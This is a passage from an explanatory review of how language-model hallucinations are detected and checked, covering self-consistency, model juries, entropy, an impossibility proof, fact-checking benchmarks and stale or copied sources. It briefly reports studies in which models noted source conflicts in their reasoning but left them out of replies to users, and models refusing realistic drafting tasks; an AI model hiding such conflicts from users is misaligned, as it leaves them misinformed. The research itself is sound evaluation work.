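Suppose that *A* has a 50% chance of being true, and that each witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability of *A* to 75%, and a second, independent report raises it to 90%. If the second witness copies the first, the probability stays at 75%. If both witnesses are equally likely to report *A* whether it is true or false, then *r*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and their agreement leaves the probability at 50%.

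Laurence BonJour claimed that agreement among independent witnesses could justify a belief even if no witness had any credibility alone. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson showed that this is false under the definitions used here, although Huemer later came to doubt those definitions. Even with credible, independent witnesses, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more probable. But in computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases, for almost all the measures philosophers have proposed.

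To apply the formula to language models, a developer has to know each ratio *r*, which compares how often a model gives an answer when the answer is true and when it is false. The developer can estimate *r* only with a set of questions whose true answers are already known. The developer also has to know how often the "witnesses" make the same mistakes.

### Asking the same model again

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Manakul, Liusie and Gales based SelfCheckGPT (2023) on the idea that facts a model has learned tend to recur across its answers, while invented ones tend to vary. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a typical version of this check. The model first answers with the randomness switched off, then answers several more times with it on. The system uses another prompt to compare each of these answers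 with the original. If at least half agree with it, the system returns the original answer. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) made the test harder by placing an irrelevant sentence before the question. In one prompt, a statement that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career came before the question of which EP Rosalía released in 2019. The score measures how little the model's answers change when such sentences are added.

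Wu and colleagues report each method's AUROC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The figures are averages over 16 models.

| Questions | Stable when context changes | Stable when repeated | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
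| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Stability is therefore evidence of truth, and strong evidence on some kinds of question. Asking a model how confident it is gave almost no information. But stability was misleading on many of the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues call these questions "biased", meaning that the models kept giving the same wrong answer whatever sentence came first.

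This method cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three small models on questions about financial reports, sampling eight more answers to each question. Qwen3-8B's answers were unanimous on 82% of the questions. Nearly a quarter of those unanimous answers were false, which amounts to 19% of all its answers. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were unanimous on only 36% of the questions, and about one in seven of those was false. On a second set of financial questions, unanimous errors made up only 4 to 7% of each model's answers. The reliability of a unanimous answer therefore depends on the model and the set of questions.

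*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 95%. Among these, repeated sampling separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B, hardly better than guessing. More samples would not fix this, because extra sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged (Cai, Wang and colleagues, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, 2026).

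*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) calculates how much agreement among attempts would be enough to establish that an answer is correct. If we know that no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/*L* of the wrong attempts, then none can make up more than 1/*L* of all attempts, so any answer with a larger share must be right. A majority is enough if wrong attempts always split evenly between two answers (*L* = 2). But if they all give the same wrong answer (*L* = 1), even unanimous agreement doesn't establish that the answer is right.

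In the paper's experiments, the median *L* for each model was between 1.33 and 1.50, which would put the threshold between 67% and 75%. But about half of the wrong cases were more concentrated than the median, so an answer that passes this threshold can still be wrong. The paper measures *L* on problems whose answers a program can compute, then proposes applying the threshold to questions without known answers. That works only if wrong answers to those questions are equally scattered. If a museum has changed its price since the model was trained, every attempt may give the same wrong answer, the old price.

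Inconsistency is more informative than consistency in one respect, because it can reveal an error without any outside check. If a model gives both 108 and 126 euros as the museum's price for the same group on the same day, at least one answer is false. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to be consistent, because some failures, such as telling different users different things, are hard or impossible to see in any single answer. But a model trained to be consistent might also be consistent when it is wrong, which would make its consistency weaker evidence of truth. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this worry. Among models with similar benchmark performance, the more self-consistent ones were more vulnerable to mistakes, although consistency did not predict where any single model was vulnerable.

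A developer can show a model its own answer and ask whether it is correct, instead of asking the question again. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares the probability that the model would reply "True" with the probability it originally gave the answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, asking the model to check its answer raised the AUROC of Qwen-7B from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, it lowered the AUROC of TinyLlama from 0.56 to 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tended to be surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones. A developer could reverse the confidence scores and get an AUROC of 0.64, but would need an answer key to know that they should be reversed.

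### Asking several models

Different models can also agree on a wrong answer, though they might seem closer to Lewis's independent witnesses. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among models from different families can identify good solutions better than process reward models, which are trained to grade each step of a solution. A panel of four models was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but it was unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions. The researchers judged four of the six to be genuine errors.

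In one of the four, all the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. They had followed a textbook convention, so the error is mild, but it is a good example of a shared one. Someone who saw only the four answers would have had no reason to doubt them.

Models often share errors in other settings too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one large collection of results, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

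*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors limit a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one, and even identifying the best single model required an answer key.

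Evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer shared more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which had models judge which of two responses was better, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Combining leading commercial models with open ones worked best in that study, which recommends using a small set of trusted examples to choose how to combine votes.

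In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and a group of people classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the people's joint verdict. The people may have been wrong in some cases, since a student's difficulty is hard to observe. Even so, a researcher who had only the models' labels would have overestimated the models.

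### Signals inside the model

A developer who runs the model can also see the probabilities behind each word. If the possible next tokens have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, their entropy is

*H* = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> log *p*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. For the highly confident answers in *The Alignment Paradox*, where repetition was nearly useless, final-layer entropy reached an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen-8B.

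Mason and Anand tested entropy on four small models with 200 questions, half of which had no answer because they concerned things such as invented people or future events. Entropy gave an AUROC of 0.76. The models' stated confidence gave between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than chance, because the models stated the highest confidence when they made up something plausible. Wu and colleagues had found stated confidence uninformative, perhaps because their questions all had real answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that wrong answers usually came with lower stated confidence, but not reliably enough to separate them from right ones across model families. High stated confidence can therefore accompany right answers in one setting and wrong answers in another, and a developer can learn which applies only by comparing it with known answers.

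The relationship between entropy and error can also reverse. The models' entropy was lower when they invented citations than when they gave real ones. Producing a plausible author and year is easier than recalling the details of an actual paper. Mason and Anand conclude that entropy measures how confidently the model generates text, not whether the text is correct, so they checked citations by looking up whether the source exists.

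Their main experiment used entropy to decide which answers to check. Checking the 30% of responses with the highest entropy raised the share of acceptable responses from 75.8% to 90.2%. Checking a random 30% would have raised it to about 83%, if every check corrected the error it found. Entropy made checking more efficient, but the checks still needed a source that had the correct answer.

Mason and Anand describe access to these signals as a way out of the limits of text. It can help to expose a model that is inventing an answer, because a checker with access to the probabilities has more information than one with only the words. But it does not solve the problem of the museum's price. The model has the same parameters and is given the same leaflet whether or not the price has gone up, so it computes the same probabilities and copies "12 euros" with low entropy in both situations. Mason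 and Anand accept a version of this point, since one of their conditions for honest answers is that the system can use information about the state of the world.

Suppose the chatbot's developer phones 200 museums and finds that prices the system gave with a high confidence score were right 95% of the time. A high score is then good evidence that the price is right for a museum nobody has phoned. But the 95% figure came from the phone calls, and it will be out of date if many museums raise their prices in January, even though the scores will stay the same.

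### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that for most collections of possible worlds, a detector cannot learn what is true from true statements alone, however many it is given and however much computing power it has. Their proof builds on work by E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 on how a learner could identify a language from examples.

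In their model, each possible world is the set of statements that are true in it. The detector is given the collection of possible worlds, *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on, but not which of them is the real one, *K*. An adversary lists the statements in *K* one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as each appears eventually. *G* is the set of statements a language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if *G* contains any statement outside *K*. After each new true statement, the detector can check finitely many times whether a given statement is in a given *L*<sub>*i*</sub> or in *G*. It then guesses whether *G* lies entirely within *K*. The detector succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it can never identify that point.

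For example, let the number *k* stand for the statement "The museum opens on day *k*". If the museum closes for good after day *n*, the true statements are {1, …, *n*}. If it never closes, they are all the positive whole numbers. The possible worlds are the sets {1, …, *n*} for every *n*, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. The chatbot claims that the museum will open every day, so *G* is the set of all positive whole numbers, and the chatbot hallucinates if the museum ever closes for good.

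Suppose that some detector succeeds in every one of these worlds. The adversary can then proceed as follows:

1. List 1 again and again. This is a complete list of truths for a museum that closes after day 1, so the detector must eventually answer "hallucinates".
2. When it does, list 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this went on forever, the museum would never close, so the detector must eventually answer "does not hallucinate".
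3. When it does, repeat the last number listed, *n*. This would be a complete list for a museum that closes after day *n*, so the detector must eventually return to "hallucinates".
4. When it does, continue with *n* + 1, *n* + 2 and so on, and keep alternating in this way.

Every round adds at least one new number, so every whole number eventually appears. The finished list therefore describes a museum that never closes, and the detector should have settled on "does not hallucinate". Instead it keeps switching between answers forever. If a detector stopped switching at some stage, it would be wrong in the world that the list would then describe. So no detector succeeds in all of these worlds. At every moment, the statements listed so far fit both a museum that is about to close and one that never will. This is the leaflet argument applied to a text that keeps growing.

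Angluin found the general condition for identifying *K* from such a list. Every set *L*<sub>*i*</sub> in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite subset *T*<sub>*i*</sub> such that no *L*<sub>*j*</sub> containing *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is a proper subset of *L*<sub>*i*</sub>. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in this collection, because any finite sample of it has a largest member *m*, and {1, …, *m*} contains the whole sample.

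Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations is possible exactly when identifying *K* is. If a program can identify *K*, a detector can run it and check more and more of the model's statements against the program's current guess. Conversely, given a detector, a program can treat each possible world as a language model's output and use the detector to check it for hallucinations. A world that lacks some true statement is ruled out once that statement appears on the list. A world that contains all the truths and some falsehoods never conflicts with the list, but the detector eventually flags it. The program always chooses the earliest candidate that passes both tests, and eventually that candidate is *K*.

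Few collections meet Angluin's condition. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) summarizes Gold's result as showing that essentially no interesting collection that includes an infinite set is identifiable. Generating true statements is easier. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite sets, a program can learn from such a list to generate new true statements without ever identifying *K*. In this model, a system can therefore learn to make only true statements even when no detector could learn to confirm that it does.

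Labeled false statements make detection possible for every countable collection. Suppose the list eventually includes every possible statement, each marked true or false. The detector outputs "does not hallucinate" until it finds a statement that is marked false and that the model can produce. From then on, it outputs "hallucinates". If the museum closes after day 40, for example, the list will eventually contain "The museum opens on day 41", marked false.

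Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training detectors with expert feedback. The theorem gives less support than it seems to, because it assumes that someone eventually labels every statement, including those the model gets wrong. The detector therefore does not have to generalize from a few labels to new cases, as a useful detector would. The labels also have to come from people or instruments that can tell whether a statement is true, so the theorem assumes the outside information that the museum's checker lacks.

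The impossibility result is also limited, because it applies to a detector that must never fail for any world in the collection or any order of the list, and must catch even a single false statement among infinitely many true ones. A practical detector only has to be right often enough about likely worlds. A developer would usually be content to know that the error rate was below 1%, and Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a relaxed version of this kind.

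Other simplifications make the detector's task easier than it is in practice. The analysis assumes that every statement is plainly true or false, that the list of truths contains no errors, and that computing time is unlimited. It also leaves out prompts and assumes that facts never change, whereas a museum can change a price overnight. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) surveys research since the 1980s on lists that contain false entries. For detectors trained on labeled examples, Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false statements they need and what happens when some labels are wrong. Wrong labels do occur in practice. Seo and colleagues found 117 among 1,749 examples, even though those labels covered only whether a document supports a statement.

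## How factual claims are checked against the world

People usually check a claim by looking it up, so the result depends on a text that somebody has chosen to trust. Most automatic fact-checking works the same way. A program that fact-checks the museum chatbot's answer against a price list does the same thing as one that checks whether the answer is grounded in the leaflet, but with a different document. The main methods differ in who chose the document and how much of it the checker reads.

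### An answer key, an encyclopedia, a search engine

The simplest reference is a list of answers. For SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, one person wrote each short question with its answer, and another answered it independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A second language model compares the tested model's answers with the key and grades each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader only has to recognize when two answers match, such as "4 May" and "the fourth of May", so it doesn't need to know the subject.

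An answer key can't list every claim that a page of free text might contain. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore split biographies written by language models into short claims and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. A true claim lowered the score if Wikipedia didn't include it.

Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) replaced the encyclopedia with Google searches. For each claim, a language model wrote a series of queries, read the results and decided whether they supported the claim. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. The annotators had worked from Wikipedia, so part of SAFE's advantage may come from its access to more sources.

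SAFE's main weakness was its reliance on search extracts, which can be on the right topic and still give the wrong fact. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, describe a true claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic Covid-19 by 90%. The system they tested retrieved an extract with the 70% figure from a different arm of the trial and labeled the claim false.

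Newer tests combine these methods. Google's FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025), includes 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using a search engine, and the researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the draft. They then removed every question that any of five open models could answer without searching. Three people checked each remaining answer on the web. They had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed it and rejected it if reliable sources disagreed about it, but nobody examined the subject of the question directly at any stage.

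### Does the difference between grounding and truth disappear?

If fact-checkers only compare texts with other texts, a sceptic could argue that "true" just means "grounded in a source we prefer". The sceptic would be right about the program that runs the check, which processes an old leaflet and a carefully verified answer key in the same way.

A benchmark's answer key can contain mistakes, so matching it does not prove that an answer is true. Google complained that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. OpenAI, which created SimpleQA, had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the items were faulty.

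How well a reference can substitute for the facts depends partly on where it came from. The leaflet records what the museum planned to charge in 2023, while a receipt from this morning records what the desk charged today. The reference must also be independent of the answer. If the museum let its chatbot write the price page on its website, the page would repeat the chatbot's mistakes. Finally, the reference's value depends on whether observations can correct it. A visitor who pays 14 euros at the desk has a reason to correct the price list, but the 2023 leaflet supports a price of 12 euros whatever the desk charges.

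A fact-check concludes that a claim is true from two premises, that the reference supports the claim and that the reference is right on this point. A checker can establish the first by comparing the texts. The second requires someone to observe the thing itself, though this may have happened years earlier, when somebody recorded what they saw.

### References that are not prose

A checker can test some claims directly instead of relying on written sources. Suppose a chatbot states that the command `round(2.5)` in the programming language Python gives 3. Running the command in a current version gives 2, because Python now rounds halves to the nearest even number. A search could still find plenty of support for 3, since many people learned at school to round halves up and older versions of Python did the same.

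| Claim | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| `round(2.5)` gives 3 in Python | Running it | Other versions of Python |
| A software package with this name exists | The package registry | Whether the package is safe and does what the answer claims |
| A court decided this case in 2019 | The court's docket | Whether the ruling supports the argument |
| An adult ticket costs 14 euros | Buying one | Next month's price |
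| Triphosgene boils at 206 °C | Measuring it | Impurities, air pressure and instrument error |
| The museum will raise its prices next year | Nothing yet | The claim itself, until next year |
| The museum's prices are fair | No agreed test | What counts as fair |
| A visitor came in only to escape the rain | The visitor's own account | Whether the visitor is honest |

A package registry and a docket also consist of text, but they are not descriptions like an encyclopedia article. An installation program fetches packages from the registry, so installation fails if the registry has no entry under the package's name. The entry is therefore part of what makes the claim that the package exists true, and HalluHard's test for invented packages relies on this.

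Lawyers can detect invented cases by searching court records, but many have failed to do so. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. A records search would have exposed the 15 cases. Checking the quotations takes more work, because someone has to open the opinions and look for the words.

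These checks have weaknesses too. Running a program on ten inputs doesn't show what it does on others. An attacker can register a harmful package under a name that language models tend to invent. Looking up the name in the package registry then succeeds, but the registry is no longer independent of the models' output, because the entry exists only because models invented the name. Measurements also vary, so the FACTS answer key accepts any boiling point between 203 and 206 °C for triphosgene.

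Checking against the world fails for forecasts, contested judgments and private facts, each for a different reason. Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome until it happens, although a checker can test whether the data behind the forecast are right. For a judgment such as "the prices are fair", people may agree on every price and still disagree about whether they are fair. A private fact may be definite, but the checker has no access to it.

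Benchmarks mostly leave out claims that are hard to settle. For the search questions in FACTS, three raters had to agree that each answer was correct, was the only possible one, and was unlikely to change within five years. The scores therefore cover the claims that are easiest to settle and cannot be generalized to forecasts or advice.

### Recent scores

FACTS reports separate scores for grounding, recall from memory, answering with a search engine, and answering questions about images. The figures below are percentages from December 2025, and all the models shown now have more capable successors.

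| Model | Grounding | Recall | Search | Average, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 45.9 |

o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same average, but o3 was far better at recalling facts and far worse at keeping to a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score of all 15 models, yet it did worse than GPT-5 mini with a search engine. A developer who chose a model by its average could easily get one that is weak at the task in hand.

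A model can also have a low recall score because it often declines to answer. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the recall questions and was right on half of those it attempted. o3 declined only 2% and was right on 58% of its attempts.

Google's models may have had an advantage on recall, since Gemini both drafted the answers and graded the responses. When Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with those of a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, the ranking stayed the same. That comparison does not address bias from the drafting, which excluded any question for which Gemini found no answer on Wikipedia. In the search part, Google's models were probably at a disadvantage, because the researchers dropped questions that a Gemini model could answer without searching.

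More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

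The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is

*h* = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted),

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. If *a* is the share of correct answers, the share of all answers that are wrong is *h*(1 − *a*), and the net score is 100 × [*a* − *h*(1 − *a*)]. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and mostly declines the rest. By the same arithmetic, Fable 5.1 gets about 22% wrong. It knows more than Carbon, but a user who receives an answer from Carbon has better grounds for believing it.

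Models have improved quickly on this test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the best net score in November 2025 was 13. Gemini 3 Pro then had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered around 41% of the questions incorrectly. Scores on the old and new versions of the test are not directly comparable, but the new version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. In September 2026, on the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy between Sol and Astra.

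General ability predicts these results poorly. *AA-Omniscience*, the 2025 paper that introduced the test, found that Llama 3.1 405B did better than Kimi K2 Thinking, a more capable model overall. An AI agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources, so the answer key is again an interpretation of selected texts.

### When search results conflict

A checker that searches the web has to deal with sources that disagree. Voss gives Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate as 4.2%, citing AA-Omniscience, but Artificial Analysis's page lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Voss may have confused the two models or reported hallucinations as a share of all answers, which for Carbon is close to 5%. A program that found only Voss's article would mark the correct figure of 11% as false. Artificial Analysis's page is the better source here because the company ran the test and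 the article's figure is supposed to come from that page.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote the questions in *SealQA* so that a search returns conflicting answers or no correct one, and spent over an hour on each. For the hardest set, they kept 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, had failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 answered 15.3% of these correctly without searching and 43.2% with its search tools. On a broader set of 254 questions, it reached 63.8%. The questions were already public when GPT-5 was tested, so it may have had access to some of the answers.

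These percentages come from questions chosen because models failed them, so models do much better on ordinary searches. The questions are also hard for people. On a sample of 50 from the broader set, five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8%, and the best reached 64%. The strongest model in that comparison, o3, scored 28%.

Search results made some models less accurate. When Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. o3 did better when the results conflicted (34.7% correct) than when they contained no correct answer (30.0%), since conflicting results at least include the right answer. Finding that answer is only part of the difficulty. Even when GPT-4.1 received the right document and nothing else, its accuracy was just 48%.

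Usmanova and colleagues tested ten systems on four collections of claims, two of which include the label "conflicting evidence". The F1 scores for this label ranged from 0 to 0.22. Random guessing scored 0.14 on one collection and 0.13 on the other, and most of the systems did worse. The label is rare, which makes it hard to learn, but the researchers also blame its definition. It covers both evidence that conflicts and claims that cherry-pick from evidence that doesn't, so a person would have trouble applying it consistently.

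The same study shows that a high score can have little to do with evidence. Sanctuary, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest, was right on 71% of claims from fact-checking websites but on only 37% of climate claims from social media. A simple program that used only the wording of each claim, without any evidence, was right on 60% of the climate claims because it had learned which wordings tended to go with which label.

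Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 of the claims from fact-checking websites under three conditions:

| What the model received | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 51 (81%) |
| The claim and passages from a simple keyword search | 24 (38%) |
| The claim and the evidence that human annotators had selected | 55 (87%) |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, and human-selected evidence also raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points for the smaller Llama models. But Opus did well without any evidence, possibly because these claims were in its training data. Its low score with retrieved passages may also overstate how badly it did. If a passage doesn't address the claim, "not enough information" is the right verdict on whether the passage supports it, but the benchmark counts that as an error about the truth. A second round of searching for claims where the model's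 verdict was uncertain raised accuracy only to 48%.

### Outdated sources

Facts that change often are particularly hard to check. In SealQA, o3 correctly answered 39% of the questions whose answers never change, but 17% of those whose answers usually change within a year.

Suppose the museum's chatbot correctly replies that an adult ticket costs 14 euros. A checker searches the web and finds the museum's current price list, which gives 14 euros, but also the 2023 leaflet and a travel guide that copied its price, which both give 12. A majority vote among these sources would reject the correct answer. To avoid this, the checker has to add a date to the claim ("costs 14 euros in December 2026") and establish when each source was accurate. The date on a page is only a rough indication, because the travel guide may have added new photographs last week without updating the price.

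The most useful source for checking a claim is usually one from close to the time the claim is about. The newspaper that reported the opening of Bob Marley's museum in May 1986 is better evidence of that event than a web page written decades later. The newest source is best for a current price, and if the checker has no recent source, it can still report that the price was 12 euros in 2023.

Answer keys also go out of date. One published FACTS question is "cristian mijares record", and the key gives the boxer's 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The benchmark's rules require answers that are stable or tied to a date, but this question has no date, and one more fight would make the key wrong. For each SealQA answer, Pham and colleagues record the year it last changed and the date it should be reviewed. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks leading chatbots the same questions every day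 and, according to *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, plans to score timeliness separately from factuality.

### Sources that copy one another

In February 2009, shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user of the German Wikipedia added a false name, "Wilhelm", to his long list of first names. *Bild*, Spiegel Online and other news outlets repeated it. When Wikipedia's editors asked for a source, one editor cited Spiegel Online. The user then explained the prank on the media blog BILDblog.

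For a day or so, a program that searched the web for the minister's name would have found an encyclopedia and several large news organizations in agreement. But the news organizations had copied the encyclopedia, so their reports added no evidence. The later citation compounded the problem by making the encyclopedia article appear to rest on an independent source.

A checker can look for signs of copying, such as identical wording or a shared spelling mistake, and trace each report back to its author's source. Counting the websites that agree doesn't replace these checks. In Guttenberg's case, the useful reference was a record not taken from Wikipedia, such as the register of births. Language models make the problem harder because a website that publishes a model's answer can later appear as a source for that answer.

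### Errors in the answer key

One image question in FACTS is to identify an orange locomotive in a photograph and give the year it was introduced. The answer key identifies it as number 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway and gives the year as 1949. One model's answer was that it was an EMD FT, a type introduced in 1939, and that this one dated from 1945. The judge marked both years as contradicting the key.

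The key may well be wrong. The manufacturer stopped building the FT in 1945, so if the model named the right type, 1949 can't be the year of construction or the year the type appeared. The question is also unclear, since "introduced" could refer to the type or to this engine. The locomotive is in a railway museum in Puebla, Mexico, and its builder's plate, if it still has one, would help settle the matter.

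Mistakes in the answer key lower the score of a model that is always right, just as faulty labels lower the score of a flawless checker. A model that has learned the same mistakes can score higher, which is a particular risk when the model and the key both rely on Wikipedia. Small differences near the top of a ranking may therefore reflect agreement with the key's errors.

Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 apparent errors by fact-checking systems. Both reviewers judged 38% of them to be labeling mistakes or matters of interpretation. The sample is small, and the reviewers agreed only moderately. The researchers recommend treating gaps of less than about five points between systems as noise.

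Publishing an answer key lets outsiders find and report its mistakes, but it also lets developers train on the answers, deliberately or not. Google has released half of the FACTS recall questions and keeps the rest private, so only Google and its partners can correct the private half.

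## Choosing a check when the three verdicts disagree

Even with a perfect answer key, developers would still have to decide what a chatbot should do when its source is wrong. Given the outdated leaflet, the museum's chatbot could repeat the old total of 108 euros, correct it to 126, or give the old total and warn that prices may have changed. The best reply depends on the task, as does whether the chatbot should tell visitors about a rooftop café that exists but isn't mentioned in any document.

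### Repeat, correct or report

Repeating the source is right when the reader wants to know about the document itself. An auditor who asks what revenue a company reported for 2023 needs the figure in the accounts, especially if it is wrong. A model that substituted the true figure without saying so would hide the error the auditor is looking for. A summary of a witness statement has to keep the witness's mistakes for the same reason. Lawyers also need to know when a file lacks an answer or contradicts itself, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on a legal language model, includes tests of whether the model can recognize each problem. *OrbitAI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026), a small test of a workplace assistant, counts a refusal as the correct answer when the company's records don't contain the information.

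Strict grounding passes the source's errors on to the reader. A visitor asking how much money to bring needs the museum's current admission price, even if the source gives the price from 2023. For open questions like this one, factual truth should take priority over grounding, but the model then has to contradict the source, often from memory.

A model's memory can contain the same errors as the documents. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) put 59 questions to five models, without showing them any documents, about official texts that their publishers had later corrected. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither version. Of the 127 that gave one version, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. For example, all five models answered that a certain safety test for plastics in contact with food is not mandatory, which matches the first published text of the regulation but not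 the corrected text. A model allowed to overrule its sources could therefore reintroduce an old error into a corrected document, although the study did not test how often that happens.

Reporting the conflict avoids most of these problems, but the model first has to detect it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) selected 86 multiple-choice questions on health, economics and psychology that five recent models could each answer correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. The five models mostly switched to the document's answer. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the reply to the user.

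Luo and colleagues also placed the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. Luo and colleagues argue that models should become more cautious as the possible harm grows, but none of the five did so consistently.

How often a model follows a false source depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before a question about the same fact. Without further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first committed to an answer from memory, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In a further test, models told to use only the document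 gave its answer nearly every time, while those told to use their own knowledge gave it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the questions concern obscure works, so it may have been reasonable for a model without a confident answer of its own to follow the sentence. Even so, a rate of "following the source" is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

A developer who can't tell in advance whether the retrieved text is reliable can also choose how much to trust it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a single parameter that sets the weight of the retrieved text relative to the model's own knowledge. Methods that always follow the text did badly when it was wrong, and a method that relied on the model's own knowledge gained nothing from correct text. The compromise helped most when the model's own knowledge was useful and the text was unreliable. On questions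 about housing law, where one model's unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time, the best setting was close to full trust in the text.

### A passage that makes wood magnetic

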